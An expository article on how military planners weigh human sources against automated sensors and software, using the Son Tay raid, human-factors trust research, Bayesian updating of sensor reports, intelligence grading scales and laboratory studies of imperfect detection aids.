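# Trust in automated sensors and reliance on non-human intelligence in military planning

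## Human sources, automated sensors and the meaning of trust

Military intelligence is information about an enemy, the terrain or the weather, collected and interpreted to help a commander plan. Some of it comes from people, such as agents, scouts and prisoners of war. The rest comes from machines, such as cameras on aircraft and satellites, radars, radio receivers, sensors buried beside roads, and the software that interprets their data. Commanders can rarely check a report in person before acting on it, so they have to decide how far to rely on it. Relying on a poor source or ignoring a good one can lead to deaths. Psychologists and human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) have examined this decision since at least the 1980s, mostly in aviation and industry, and military researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

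### The decision to raid Son Tay

In May 1970 American analysts searching aerial photographs for prison camps noticed a compound at Son Tay, west of Hanoi. Someone inside had arranged prisoners' uniforms in the courtyard to spell SAR, for search and rescue, and rocks to form a K, another rescue code. *Groupthink, Politics, and the Decision to Attempt the Son Tay Rescue* (Amidon, 2005) describes how planners learned they would depend almost entirely on photographs, because the United States had few informants in North Vietnam and the North Vietnamese revealed little by radio. Early summer pictures showed prisoners in the compound, but by August the photo interpreters saw less activity. Of eight low-level drone flights sent to photograph the camp, six ended in mechanical failure or anti-aircraft fire and two missed it, the last because the drone banked as it passed overhead and photographed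 the sky.

High-altitude pictures in early October showed no sign of prisoners. Flights on 2 and 6 November seemed to show life in the camp again, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Into Son Tay* (2018). On 19 November, a day before launch, the planners received a report from a human source whose existence the CIA had kept from them. The source was an official in the North Vietnamese ministry responsible for prisoners and had worked for the Americans for more than a year. He said that Son Tay held no prisoners and named a different camp, Dong Hoi.

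Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, reviewed the evidence overnight. In the morning their director, Lieutenant General Donald Bennett, brought the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff two equal stacks of paper, one supporting the view that the prisoners were still there and the other that they were gone. He put the odds at 50/50 (DIA, 2014) and recommended going ahead, and Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird agreed. The 56 raiders landed early on 21 November, found no prisoners and left within half an hour with two minor injuries. The North Vietnamese had moved the prisoners in July.

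The leaders may have discounted the photographs as well as the official's report. Admiral Harry Train, who worked for the Chairman at the time of the raid, said that the photographs alone had shown the camp to be empty, since nobody had walked on the grass for ten days. Amidon takes this remark from a 1993 book by Lucien Vandenbroucke. If Train remembered correctly, the photographs supported the official's report, though Bennett's two stacks suggest that other people read the same pictures differently. Amidon argues that the leaders ignored the official because he contradicted what they wanted to do, and Laird said in 1996 that he had not found the report believable. But the staff as a whole did not ignore the report. It led to some twelve hours of reanalysis, after which DIA's director put the odds at even.

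### What each kind of source offers

Intelligence services sort their material by how they collect it. The categories below are the ones that matter most to a planning staff.

| Kind | What collectors gather | What planners gain | Common failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence | Reports from agents, scouts, prisoners and residents | Intentions, reasons, events indoors | Fabrication, fear, bias, hearsay, slow delivery |
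| Signals intelligence | Intercepted communications and radar emissions | Locations of transmitters, orders in the enemy's own words | Radio silence, encryption, planted messages |
| Imagery | Photographs, infrared and radar pictures | Buildings, vehicles and terrain over wide areas | Cloud, camouflage, decoys, out-of-date pictures |
| Ground and acoustic sensors | Vibration, sound, magnetic disturbance | A continuous watch on a road or perimeter | Animals, weather, civilian traffic, deliberate noise |

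Machines have the advantage in coverage, speed and persistence. An aircraft can photograph more ground in an afternoon than a patrol could walk in a month, and a seismic sensor beside a trail keeps recording through the night. But machines cannot directly record a plan or a reason. A picture of forty trucks facing south could equally show an attack, a supply run or a deception, and a well-placed clerk might know which it is.

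Signals intelligence and photographs helped with different parts of planning the Son Tay raid, but neither established who was in the camp's cells. *Son Tay* (2018), a short history by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, credits signals intelligence with locating enemy fighter aircraft and helping to plot routes that air-defence radars could not cover. It also rejects later claims that the agency knew the camp was empty. Photographs showed the walls, towers and courtyard in enough detail for the CIA to build a tabletop model and for the raiders to rehearse 170 times in a full-size mock-up.

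The photographs also misled planners about more than the prisoners. Planners had measured the courtyard and expected a helicopter to fit, but the trees had grown for six months and the helicopter hit them as it came down. A compound four hundred metres away, labelled "Secondary School" on the intelligence maps, housed more than a hundred enemy troops, whom the Americans discovered only because one helicopter landed there by mistake. The first error came from stale data and the second from interpretation, because the camera had recorded the building accurately but somebody had mislabelled it. An enemy can cause either kind of error deliberately with decoys and camouflage, and can jam or spoof a radio link so that the newest data are lost or falsified.

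Human reports fail for more personal reasons. A paid agent may invent material to keep his pay, a prisoner may say whatever he thinks will end the questioning, and an exile may exaggerate the weakness of a government he hates. Honest people also misremember. A declassified CIA memorandum describes a check on one source who had reported an installation holding Americans near the city of Son Tay. Photographs confirmed a walled compound with a guard tower at the location he gave, but the number and position of the buildings did not match his description. The check could support his claim about a wall but not his claim that Americans were held behind it.

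Analysts sometimes misread an accurate report. Henry Kissinger, who was National Security Advisor at the time, wrote in his memoirs that a prisoner had sent a coded message saying the camp was "closed" on 14 July. Military analysts took this to mean that the gates were locked, not that the camp was no longer in use.

The boundary between human and non-human sources is also less clear than it appears in the table. The rocks in the shape of a K were a message from people that arrived through a camera. An intercepted telephone call is similar, because the speaker may be lying even when the receiver works perfectly.

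### How an algorithm turns sensor data into a report

In 1970 people interpreted the data by eye. Software now does a large part of this, using similar steps for cameras and microphones. The device first records numbers, such as the brightness of each point in an image or the air pressure at each instant. Software corrects for known distortions, searches for patterns, and compares them with patterns learned from examples that people have labelled. It then scores each candidate on how closely it resembles, for example, a tank. If the score passes a threshold, the system issues a report with a label, a place and a time, and may combine it with reports from other sensors before an analyst sees it.

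If the designers set the threshold higher, the system raises fewer false alarms but misses more real targets. Anything that scores below the threshold usually doesn't appear on the map, so a commander looking at an empty map cannot tell whether nothing was there or something scored just too low. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, raises the wider worry that algorithms can determine what information people consider without revealing what they left out.

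Even a system that tests well can be hard to trust in a particular case. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022) point out in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* that a system with 99% accuracy in testing is still wrong once in a hundred cases, and the figure does not help its user recognise which case that is. The figure may not even apply if the present case is unlike anything in the training or test data. For example, a model trained on tanks in summer fields may not reliably recognise tanks under snow. Opponents can also look for such gaps. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) describe a demonstration in which pixel changes invisible to the human eye led an algorithm to label a turtle as a gun.

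### Where intelligence enters a plan

A planning staff uses intelligence at several points, and an error made early is harder to see later. The staff begins with a picture of where the enemy is, what it can do and which routes are passable. It then lists what it does not know and draws up a collection plan, which assigns each question to a source that can provide the answer in time. Next, the staff compares possible courses of action and the commander chooses one. Alongside this, target development establishes what a place is, what surrounds it and how a force could reach or strike it. Balis and O'Neill think software can speed up this process considerably as long as people remain responsible for the assumptions and inputs.

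Son Tay went wrong mainly in the collection plan. The staff relied on aircraft to find out whether the prisoners were there, although aircraft could only photograph the outside of buildings. The CIA asked its source in the ministry only in the autumn, when it had become clear that photographs would not suffice. By then the planners were assuming that the prisoners were there, as in the mission statement in the Department of Defense papers on the raid, which describes a force to "forcibly recover US prisoners of war from Son Tay prison camp". They then developed the target to a very high standard, but the prisoners had left the camp before the training began. Kissinger wrote that no briefing he heard before the decision had mentioned that the camp might be empty.

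### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, largely following *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See. The review defines trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Trust is the expectation that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to failure. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action only as far as circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and a person's confidence in their own skill can break the link between trusting a system and using it.

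Trust and reliance can diverge in either direction. An air-defence operator may trust an automated mode but have no time to switch it on. A commander may distrust a source but use it anyway, because he has nothing better or because his orders leave him no choice. Bennett did something close to this. He thought the evidence gave no better than even odds that the prisoners were there, and the raid made sense only if they were. He still recommended it, mainly because he had been assured that the raiders could get in and out safely. His choice was defensible even though the cells turned out to be empty, because the expected losses were small and the raid might have freed several dozen men.

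He was also short of time. The planners needed a particular phase of the moon, which gave them a window from 21 to 25 November, and an approaching typhoon led them to go a day early. In one account that Amidon cites, Laird regarded the decision to execute as final regardless of the new report. The soldiers had even less choice. Most of them learned the name of the target a few hours before take-off, so they risked their lives on intelligence without having had a chance to form any attitude towards it.

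The distinction between trust and reliance affects how research should be read. Konaev and colleagues list questionnaires, brain recordings and counts of how often people follow a system's advice among the measures of trust that researchers use. Strictly, counting how often people follow advice measures reliance, and a questionnaire records only the attitude people report. People's confidence in a system can differ from their willingness to use it.

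### Calibration, resolution and specificity

High trust is not good in itself, because the source may not deserve it. Bonnie Muir made this point about machines in 1987, in work that Cancro and colleagues treat as the origin of research on trust calibration. She argued that a supervisor must learn to trust a machine as much as its trustworthiness warrants and use it accordingly, which requires some idea of how it behaves. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), drawing on Muir, say that trust develops first from an accurate mental model, an understanding good enough to predict what the system will do, and then from the system's ability to perform its task correctly.

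Lee and See adopted the term calibration for the match between trust in a system and its capability. Trust above that capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. A single decision is poor evidence of either. The empty camp alone does not show that Bennett's even odds were mistaken. Judging his calibration would require looking at many occasions on which he gave even odds and checking whether the event occurred about half the time.

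Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If a staff trusts a hazy photograph taken from 80,000 feet almost as much as a sharp low-level one, its average trust might be about right, but its resolution is poor because a large difference in the quality of the source hardly changes its trust.

Specificity describes what a user trusts. With high functional specificity, a user trusts particular functions rather than the system as a whole. The Son Tay photographs deserved a great deal of trust on the position of the guard towers and much less on the number of men in the cells. People can also trust a number for more than it measures. Brigadier General Donald Blackburn, who sponsored the raid, had offered a "95 to 97 percent assurance of success", and Amidon thinks this figure strongly influenced the decision. Bennett used it to mean the raiders' chance of completing the operation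 safely, whether or not there was anyone to rescue. Multiplying it by Bennett's 50% gives a little under a one in two chance of bringing prisoners home.

Temporal specificity means that trust changes over time as conditions change. A photograph of prisoners taken in June was excellent evidence that month, but by November, after months of cloud and failed drone flights, it was weak evidence of the prisoners' current situation.

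### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See group the proper grounds for trust in a system under performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its past record. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether its present use fits what they intended. The scheme adapts earlier work on trust between people, which identified ability, integrity and benevolence as the main grounds.

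The reconnaissance aircraft's performance was a good reason to trust them, since aerial photographs had revealed the camp. Their process gave more reason for caution, because a camera records only exposed surfaces, in daylight and clear air, and prisoners spend much of their time under a roof. Their purpose gave the weakest grounds for trust, because strategic reconnaissance aircraft are meant to find and map installations, and the planners wanted a count of the prisoners.

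The same test applies to the official in Hanoi. His record was good, as the CIA described him as "usually reliable". The process was also promising, because his ministry handled prisoners and he could plausibly have known where they were. His purpose was harder to judge, because it was unclear why he was telling the Americans this and whether anyone had told him to. The planners had not known he existed, so they had no experience with him and had to rely on another agency's description.

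Lee and See report that trust tends to be robust when it rests on several grounds and is fragile when it rests on only one. They also cite research on personal relationships in which trust based on understanding someone's motives held up better than trust based only on that person's record. This may help explain why a single late report, even from a well-placed author, did not overturn six months of work.

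Trust depends only partly on evidence about the source, because people differ in their willingness to trust before they see any. Konaev and colleagues distinguish dispositional trust, a person's general tendency to trust automation, from situational trust, which depends on the circumstances, and learned trust, which comes with experience. They cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 25% of Americans. In another study, on attitudes to robots, the American participants were the most positive, so national stereotypes are a poor guide. People who tend to trust automation are not necessarily gullible. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

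### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley proposed four terms for how people deal with automation. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch it on or off. Misuse is relying on it when one should not, and disuse is rejecting it when it would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a task without proper regard for the people who must work with the result.

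Lee and See illustrate misuse with the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship that ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. They add that reliance is usually a matter of degree. A staff can act on a report, delay, send another aircraft, or go ahead with a larger reserve.

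The terms fit Son Tay only loosely, since the interpreters were people and one of the sources was a man. If the photographs could not settle who was in the cells, treating them as though they could was a form of misuse, and discounting the official looks like disuse applied to a person. If Train was right that the pictures showed an empty camp, the leaders also underused the photographs. The decision to base the whole plan on aerial photography while the CIA kept a relevant human source out of the planners' reach more faintly resembles abuse. Others made that choice for the planners, who had to accept it.

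Two further terms describe tendencies behind such errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong, or to miss something because the automation did not report it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is at least as good as the alternative. A bad outcome alone does not establish either tendency. The terms do not apply to someone who accepts a system's advice because it is usually right and is unlucky, or to someone who rejects advice from a system that really is poor. Son Tay illustrates neither, because no automated system gave advice. Amidon blames groupthink, the pull of agreement within a small and committed group, which can lead people to misread both photographs and agents.

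### How trust in a person differs

Some writers doubt that "trust" is the right word for machines. Balis and O'Neill explain that trust traditionally requires believing in the other party's goodwill as well as competence, so trusting someone means risking betrayal. Present AI systems have no motives, good or bad, so on this view a person can have confidence in them but cannot trust them. Balis and O'Neill keep the word in a reduced sense, to mean positive expectations about how the system will behave, with no assumption about motive. They also observe that the trusted party often includes the company that supplies the system, which does have motives. Although a sensor cannot intend to deceive, an enemy can use it to deceive people, for example by parking an inflatable tank where a drone will pass over it.

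The practical difference for a planner is that he can question a human source. An intelligence officer can ask an agent how he knows, when he last saw the list, and who else has access to it, and can include a question the officer already knows the answer to. The nearest equivalent with a camera is to fly another mission. Software can attach a confidence score or an explanation to its output, but Balis and O'Neill warn that an explanation is a story about a decision and can be compelling without being true. A liar can answer follow-up questions too, however, and an agent in a hostile capital may take days to reach. Amidon describes twelve hours of reanalysis in Washington but mentions no second round of questions to the official in Hanoi.

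## How much weight a sensor report deserves

A staff can question an agent again or send a second aircraft over a building, but it eventually has to decide how much the answers should change the plan. Judging whether that decision relies too much or too little on a report requires a standard for how much a report of a given quality should change the staff's estimate. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a result in probability theory that combines what the staff believed before the report with how well the source distinguishes real targets from everything else.

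### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose a staff is looking for an enemy command post in a town and gives one building a 5% chance of being it. A camera with recognition software then reports that the building is a command post. In tests, the system correctly identified 90% of command posts (its hit rate) and misidentified 10% of other buildings as command posts (its false-alarm rate).

Let H stand for "the building is a command post" and R for the report. The chance that both are true is P(H) × P(R given H). It is also P(R) × P(H given R), since the order in which one considers them makes no difference. Setting these equal gives the basic rule:

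P(H given R) = P(H) × P(R given H) ÷ P(R)

The same equation holds for "not H", the hypothesis that the building is something else. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(R), which is awkward to estimate, and leaves the odds form:

odds of H after the report = odds of H before the report × P(R given H) ÷ P(R given not H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. For a positive report it is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 90 ÷ 10 = 9. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, so the report raises the odds to 9 to 19. That is 9 chances in 28, or about 32%.

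Counting buildings gives the same answer. Among 1,000 buildings like this one, 50 are command posts, and the system reports 45 of them. It also reports 95 of the other 950 as command posts. The staff therefore receives 140 reports, of which 45 are correct. The 90% hit rate is the share of command posts that the system reports, but the commander wants to know the share of reports that are correct.

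The absence of a report is also evidence, provided the camera was working and had a clear view. The system gives no report for 10% of command posts and 90% of other buildings, so the likelihood ratio for no report is one ninth. No report therefore lowers the chance that a building is a command post from 5% to about 0.6%.

The 5% is a guess, and the result depends on it. If the staff had started at 2%, the report would have raised the chance to about 16%, and if it had started at 10%, to 50%. But stating the figure at least lets somebody dispute it. A staff that treats the report as 90% certain without stating a starting figure is still in effect assuming that the building was as likely as not to be a command post before anyone looked.

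### Agreement between sources

A human source, perhaps a resident who passes the building each day, now says that it is a command post. People in his position report 60% of real command posts and wrongly report 15% of other buildings, so his likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 15 = 4. If his errors are independent of the sensor's, the staff can multiply the odds of 9 to 19 by 4 to get 36 to 19. This raises the probability from about 32% to about 65%, even though he is a poorer source than the camera.

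The two sources are independent if, given what the building really is, a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. Suppose instead that the resident was repeating what a soldier had told him about the camera's report. He would then have said the same thing whether or not the building was a command post, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 32%. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, where a single observation arrives again by another route and looks like confirmation.

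Partial dependence is harder to spot. The camera's report and the resident's might both be based on the same aerials on the roof. Suppose the resident would be fooled by 15% of ordinary buildings in general, but by 45% of those that have already fooled the camera. If his hit rate is still 60%, his agreement multiplies the odds by only 60 ÷ 45, and the chance rises to about 39%. The overlap removes most of the apparent confirmation, even though both sources made their own observations.

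The general rule deals with this by making each new likelihood ratio conditional on everything the staff already knows. For the resident, the staff compares how likely he was to say this if the building is a command post with how likely he was to say it if it is not, taking the camera's report as given in both cases. Likewise, if the staff chose its starting figure of 5% partly because of the resident's tip, it has already used his evidence and should not multiply by 4 later.

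Staffs rarely do this arithmetic, so the accuracy of analysts' unaided judgement matters. In *Improving Tactical Intelligence Analysis*, Adelman, Donnell and colleagues (1981) gave 12 experienced American analysts and 18 newly trained Army officers an exercise with four possible enemy attack routes. The participants estimated the relative likelihood of the routes from background material, read ten messages that generally favoured two of them, and estimated again. They also judged how strongly the messages favoured one route over another. The researchers combined these judgements as likelihood ratios and compared the results with the final estimates. Analysts working unaided revised too little, a tendency psychologists call conservatism. Those using a computer program that combined the ratios revised more and separated likely routes from unlikely ones more clearly, regardless of experience.

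This is decent evidence that people under-use a series of messages, but the exercise had no correct answer. The researchers used the analysts' majority view as their guide to the most likely routes, and the program followed the same rule they used to judge everyone, so part of its advantage was built in. They classed some individuals as following Bayes' rule, others as slightly or extremely conservative, and at least one as "radical". Revising cautiously can also be sensible if several messages may describe the same column of vehicles, unless the analyst has already allowed for the overlap in the ratios.

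### When a report justifies action

A probability does not by itself determine what to do. The commander can make two mistakes with the building: he can strike it when it is not a command post, or leave it alone when it is. Call the cost of a wrong strike W and the cost of a missed target M, each measured against what the right decision would have brought. If p is the chance that the building is a command post, striking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W and holding back has an expected cost of p × M. Striking is better when

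p × M > (1 − p) × W, which is the same as p > W ÷ (W + M)

If a wrong strike and a missed target are equally bad, the threshold for striking is 50%. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad, because the building may be full of families, the threshold is 90%. The camera's report alone, at 32%, would justify a strike only if a wrong strike were less than half as bad as a missed target. With the independent human source, the probability is 65%, which would justify a strike even if a wrong strike were nearly twice as bad.

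There is no agreed way to measure these harms, and the law of armed conflict requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target whatever they think the harms are. The formula is still useful because it separates disagreements about the evidence from disagreements about the harms. Two officers may both accept the 65% estimate and still disagree about the strike because one of them thinks the town is mostly empty.

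The same 32% chance can be enough to justify checking with another sensor. Suppose a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, and the staff could send a low-flying drone with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, whose errors are independent of the camera's. A positive result would raise the chance from 32% to about 98%, which is above the 90% threshold for a strike. Without the drone, the staff would hold back, and the expected loss would be 0.32 of a missed target. With the drone, it would overlook a real command post about 1.6% of the time and strike a wrong building about 0.7% of the time. Weighting the wrong strikes by nine, the expected loss would be about 0.08. The flight is therefore worthwhile if its drawbacks, including the risk to the drone and the chance that the command post moves in the meantime, add less than roughly a quarter of a missed target to the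 expected loss.

Before the camera's report, a drone flight could not have changed the decision. Starting from 5%, even a positive result from the drone would have raised the chance only to 83%, still too low to strike. The report made the building worth a closer look. A commander would over-rely on the camera by attacking on its report alone, and under-rely on it by refusing to send the drone.

Precautions that do little harm when they prove unnecessary need even less evidence. If raising the alert at a camp needlessly does a twentieth as much harm as being caught unprepared, raising it is justified once the probability of an attack reaches just under 5%. Bennett's recommendation to raid Son Tay at even odds followed similar logic, though the risk was higher.

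### Why advertised accuracy misleads

Manufacturers and programme offices often summarise a system with one figure for accuracy, the share of all cases it classifies correctly. Accuracy alone is a poor guide when the target is rare. The camera in the example is 90% accurate, but two out of three of its reports of a command post are wrong. A device that never reported a command post would score higher, because it would be right about 95% of these buildings.

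The rarity of the reported object or event matters more than most modest improvements in the sensor. The table applies the same camera and resident to different starting chances, assuming their reports are independent.

| Chance before any report | After the camera's report | After the human source agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 8% | 27% |
| 5% | 32% | 65% |
| 20% | 69% | 90% |
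| 50% | 90% | 97% |

A test range with equal numbers of command posts and ordinary buildings corresponds to the bottom row of the table. Nine out of ten reports there would be correct, and officers who watched the trial could greatly overestimate how reliable a report would be in a town. The starting chance also depends on why the staff looked at a building. A report belongs near the top of the table if software scans every roof in a district, and lower down if patrols have already followed couriers to the building.

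A sensor's hit rate and false-alarm rate can change with conditions. Suppose the camera moves to a town where many shops have aerials, and its false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 30%. The likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 3, and the probability that a reported target is real falls from 32% to about 14%. If the hit rate instead fell from 90% to 60%, with false alarms unchanged, that probability would fall only to 24%. When targets are rare, a buyer should therefore worry at least as much about false alarms as about misses, although sales material tends to emphasize detections.

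A confidence score may not reveal the change. Cancro and colleagues found that researchers use "confidence" for different quantities. In one experiment it meant a record of past performance, and in another it meant how closely the present case matched the system's training data. They suggest checking the score against an estimate of how unfamiliar the input is, and say a user should disregard high confidence when the input is probably unlike anything in training. Such a check would help with the shop aerials only if the designers had built it to detect them.

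An enemy, unlike weather or an unfamiliar town, adapts to the sensor. Once he learns what the software looks for, he can put aerials on empty buildings, which raises the false-alarm rate, and run cables from his real headquarters to aerials elsewhere, which lowers the hit rate. If both rates reach 30%, a report is useless, because the system is as likely to produce one for a bakery as for a command post. The absence of reports also becomes weaker evidence. With a hit rate of 30% and false alarms still at 10%, it lowers the chance that a building is a command post from 5% to only about 4%, compared with 0.6% before. A careful enemy would also make the sources less independent, for instance by parking staff cars outside a decoy so that the resident and the camera make the same mistake. Rates measured before the enemy adapted are out of date, and the staff may not find out until it has struck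 several wrong buildings.

### Letters for sources and numbers for information

Staffs usually receive a grade with a report, rather than a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division devised the usual grading system during the Second World War, and NATO adopted a version of it. A letter from A to F describes the source and a number from 1 to 6 describes the information, so a report that is probably true and comes from a fairly reliable source is C2. The two are supposed to be judged separately. An implausible rumour from a trusted agent might be graded A5, and a known liar's claim that others confirm might be graded E1.

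The probability that each grade implies is less clear. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course how likely a report was to be true if it carried only a letter or only a number. The table gives the Army's wording at the time and the captains' average answers.

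| Letter | Source | Average chance of truth | Number | Information | Average chance of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 86% | 1 | Confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B | Usually reliable | 73% | 2 | Probably true | 79% |
| C | Fairly reliable | 57% | 3 | Possibly true | 61% |
| D | Not usually reliable | 36% | 4 | Doubtfully true | 38% |
| E | Unreliable | 18% | 5 | Improbable | 21% |
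| F | Cannot be judged | none asked | 6 | Cannot be judged | none asked |

NATO's 2016 doctrine keeps the six-by-six structure but uses the term "credibility" of information instead of the American manual's "accuracy". It labels grade 1 "completely credible".

The definitions behind the letters suit people better than sensors. The encyclopedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces them from FM 2-22.3, the US Army's manual for human intelligence collectors. A source earns an A if there is no doubt about its authenticity, trustworthiness or competency and it has a history of complete reliability. For a sensor, authenticity roughly means that the data came from that device and nobody altered them on the way. Trustworthiness hardly applies to a camera. Its competency varies with the target, the range and the light, so one letter for the whole device is likely to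 be wrong for some of its uses. The same camera might deserve an A for lorries on an open road at noon and a D for people under trees at dusk.

A source's history is an even worse basis for grading a sensor. Samet describes reliability as an estimate of how often a source's reports turn out to be true. For the camera in the example, that share was 32% in a town where 5% of candidate buildings were command posts, and it would be 90% where half of them were. By the captains' averages, the camera would get roughly a D in the first place and an A in the second, although the camera and its software are the same, so the grade partly reflects where the camera was pointed. The grade also covers only the reports a sensor makes, so the system doesn't rate how much weight to give the absence of a report.

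New software is hard to grade. A source without enough history should receive an F, and an algorithm that has just arrived in a theatre, or that engineers retrained last week, arguably has no relevant history. A strict grader would therefore give many of the newest systems an F, while a lenient one would reuse the previous version's grade, even though that version may have had different faults. Staffs must also decide whether the source is the camera, the algorithm or the analyst who approved the output, because each can fail separately.

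Circular reporting undermines the number grade more than the letter grade. An older NATO standard reserved grade 1 for information from a different source than what was already held on the subject, so the grader has to know where both reports originated. Samet also asks what the grade would mean if a few sources confirmed each other by reporting the same very unlikely thing. If a grader mistook the resident who merely repeats the camera for an independent source and marked his report C1, the captains would on average have given it an 87% chance of being true, but by Bayes' rule the chance is 32%.

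### How officers use the grades

The earliest field evidence comes from an exercise in which James Baker and two colleagues examined seven days of messages filed by two American divisions. *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems* (Ringel, Baker and colleagues, 1969) summarises that work. Three-quarters of the graded spot reports, the short accounts of enemy activity that units send to headquarters, received the same grade. According to Samet, that grade was B2, and 87% of all grades lay on the diagonal from A1 to F6, where the letter and the number match. The grades therefore gave staff almost no help in deciding which reports to prefer. Officers writing on plain paper left the grades out, even though the Army's new computer system would reject a message without them.

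Most of the reports may have been of similar quality, which would explain the pattern. The researchers could not rule this out because they did not know whether each report was true. But in a classroom follow-up, where instructors had prepared correct answers, officers disagreed with the instructors about half the time on the accuracy of a report and much less often on the reliability of its source. Baker's team then gave some officers a flow chart of yes-or-no questions leading to the right grade. It made them neither faster nor more accurate, and Ringel and colleagues concluded that intelligence officers did not have time for such a scheme even with help. They suspected that officers were estimating a rough probability and losing information when they converted it into one of six categories.

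Samet studied how captains read the grades. In one task, they imagined that an enemy would attack one of two camps, and that two reports each named a different camp. The reports differed only in their grades, and one always had the better letter while the other had the better number, as with A3 and C1. The captains chose the report with the better number in 72% of the pairs, and in 78% when they repeated the task two weeks later. They also estimated probabilities for combined grades, averaging about 75% for E1 and 38% for A5. Worsening the number by one step lowered the estimate about as much as worsening the letter by two.

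Giving more weight to the number is reasonable if it already takes into account the source and everything else the staff knows. But the letter is then mostly redundant, and a reader influenced by both counts the source twice. The captains seemed to recognise the overlap. Twenty-seven of the 37 treated the letter as a clue to the number when one rating was missing, contrary to the Army manual, and 24 said they could not truly judge the two separately. A later group of 74 Canadian and British analysts, who rated grades with no report attached, relied less consistently on the number. They thought E1 information more likely to be accurate than A5 information but showed no such preference between A3 and C1, and they gave the letter more weight when asked how trustworthy the information was.

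The captains agreed closely on how to rank the combined grades but not on what the grades meant. Their estimates for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" ranged from 40% to 80%. If a wrong strike were twice as bad as a missed target, the threshold for striking would be 67%, and two officers could place the same grade on opposite sides of it without knowing that they disagreed. On average, the captains rated the scales slightly adequate, and most blamed any problems on the officers who used them.

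This experiment is a limited guide to practice because Samet told the captains to assume that the grades were correct, and he excluded 12 other officers because some of their answers were incoherent. None of the tasks tested whether reports graded B2 in the field are true as often as the captains supposed.

Samet recommended replacing the pair of grades with one number for the likelihood that a report is true. Staffs would still record each source's reliability, if possible with separate ratings for different kinds of information, and use that record to direct collection. This would suit sensors much better than a single letter. He added that NATO's own analysts had argued in 1970 for a numerical system that computers could process and that would mean the same in every language. He acknowledged the main obstacle, which was that nobody had shown graders could assign these numbers accurately.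 About 70% of the reports they mark as 70% likely should prove true.

Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, propose a different remedy. They argue that present methods mask subjective judgement when they ought to guide it, and they would replace rigid all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines that depend on the context. For a sensor, that could mean asking when somebody last tested it against this kind of target, in what weather, and whether the enemy knows it is there. The answers would not fit into a letter grade, and a busy headquarters might skip the questions, as the officers in Baker's exercise skipped the grades. But the answers bear directly on the sensor's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and a staff that knows neither rate cannot work out how much a report should change its assessment.

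## Laboratory experiments with imperfect detection aids

A staff can seldom measure how often a sensor is right against a real enemy, so it is hard to say whether the staff relies on it too much or too little. In a laboratory, researchers set the aid's error rate and know the correct answer to every trial, so they can compare how people use the aid with how well it works. In most of the military experiments, people look for targets in a picture with the help of deliberately imperfect software.

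### Finding camouflaged soldiers

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a series of experiments with photographs of Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma. Students looked at about 200 slides for three-quarters of a second each. Half contained a soldier, camouflaged to varying degrees. The students also got advice from a "contrast detector", which the researchers described as a program that scanned each photograph for signs of a person. It displayed the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.

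Before seeing the contrast detector work, students expected it to make far fewer errors than another student would. The researchers told half of them that their advice would come from the detector and the other half that it would come from the previous participant, and warned both groups that it would not be perfect. On average, students predicted about 14 errors in 200 slides from the detector (93% correct) and 46 from the previous participant (77% correct). That participant was a student who had glimpsed the same slides, so the result does not show that soldiers expect a camera to do better than a trained scout.

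In one experiment, students saw the program's verdict before giving their own. Dzindolet and her colleagues assigned each student a program that was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. With every version, students were wrong more often when the program was wrong (27% of the time) than when it was right (13%). The researchers concluded that the students over-relied on the program more than they under-relied on it.

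That conclusion is open to question if over-reliance means using an aid more than its reliability warrants. A student who copied the 90% program on every slide would repeat all its mistakes but still get 90% of the slides right. The actual students relied on it less than that. The researchers calculated the two error rates from a statistical model of detection, but if the rates are treated as simple counts of mistakes that applied equally to all three versions, students with the 90% program made mistakes on about 14% of slides (0.1 × 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.13), compared with 10% if they had just copied it. Students with the 60% program made mistakes on about 19%, compared with 40% from copying. On this rough calculation, the students relied too little on the best program and avoided most of the worst one's mistakes.

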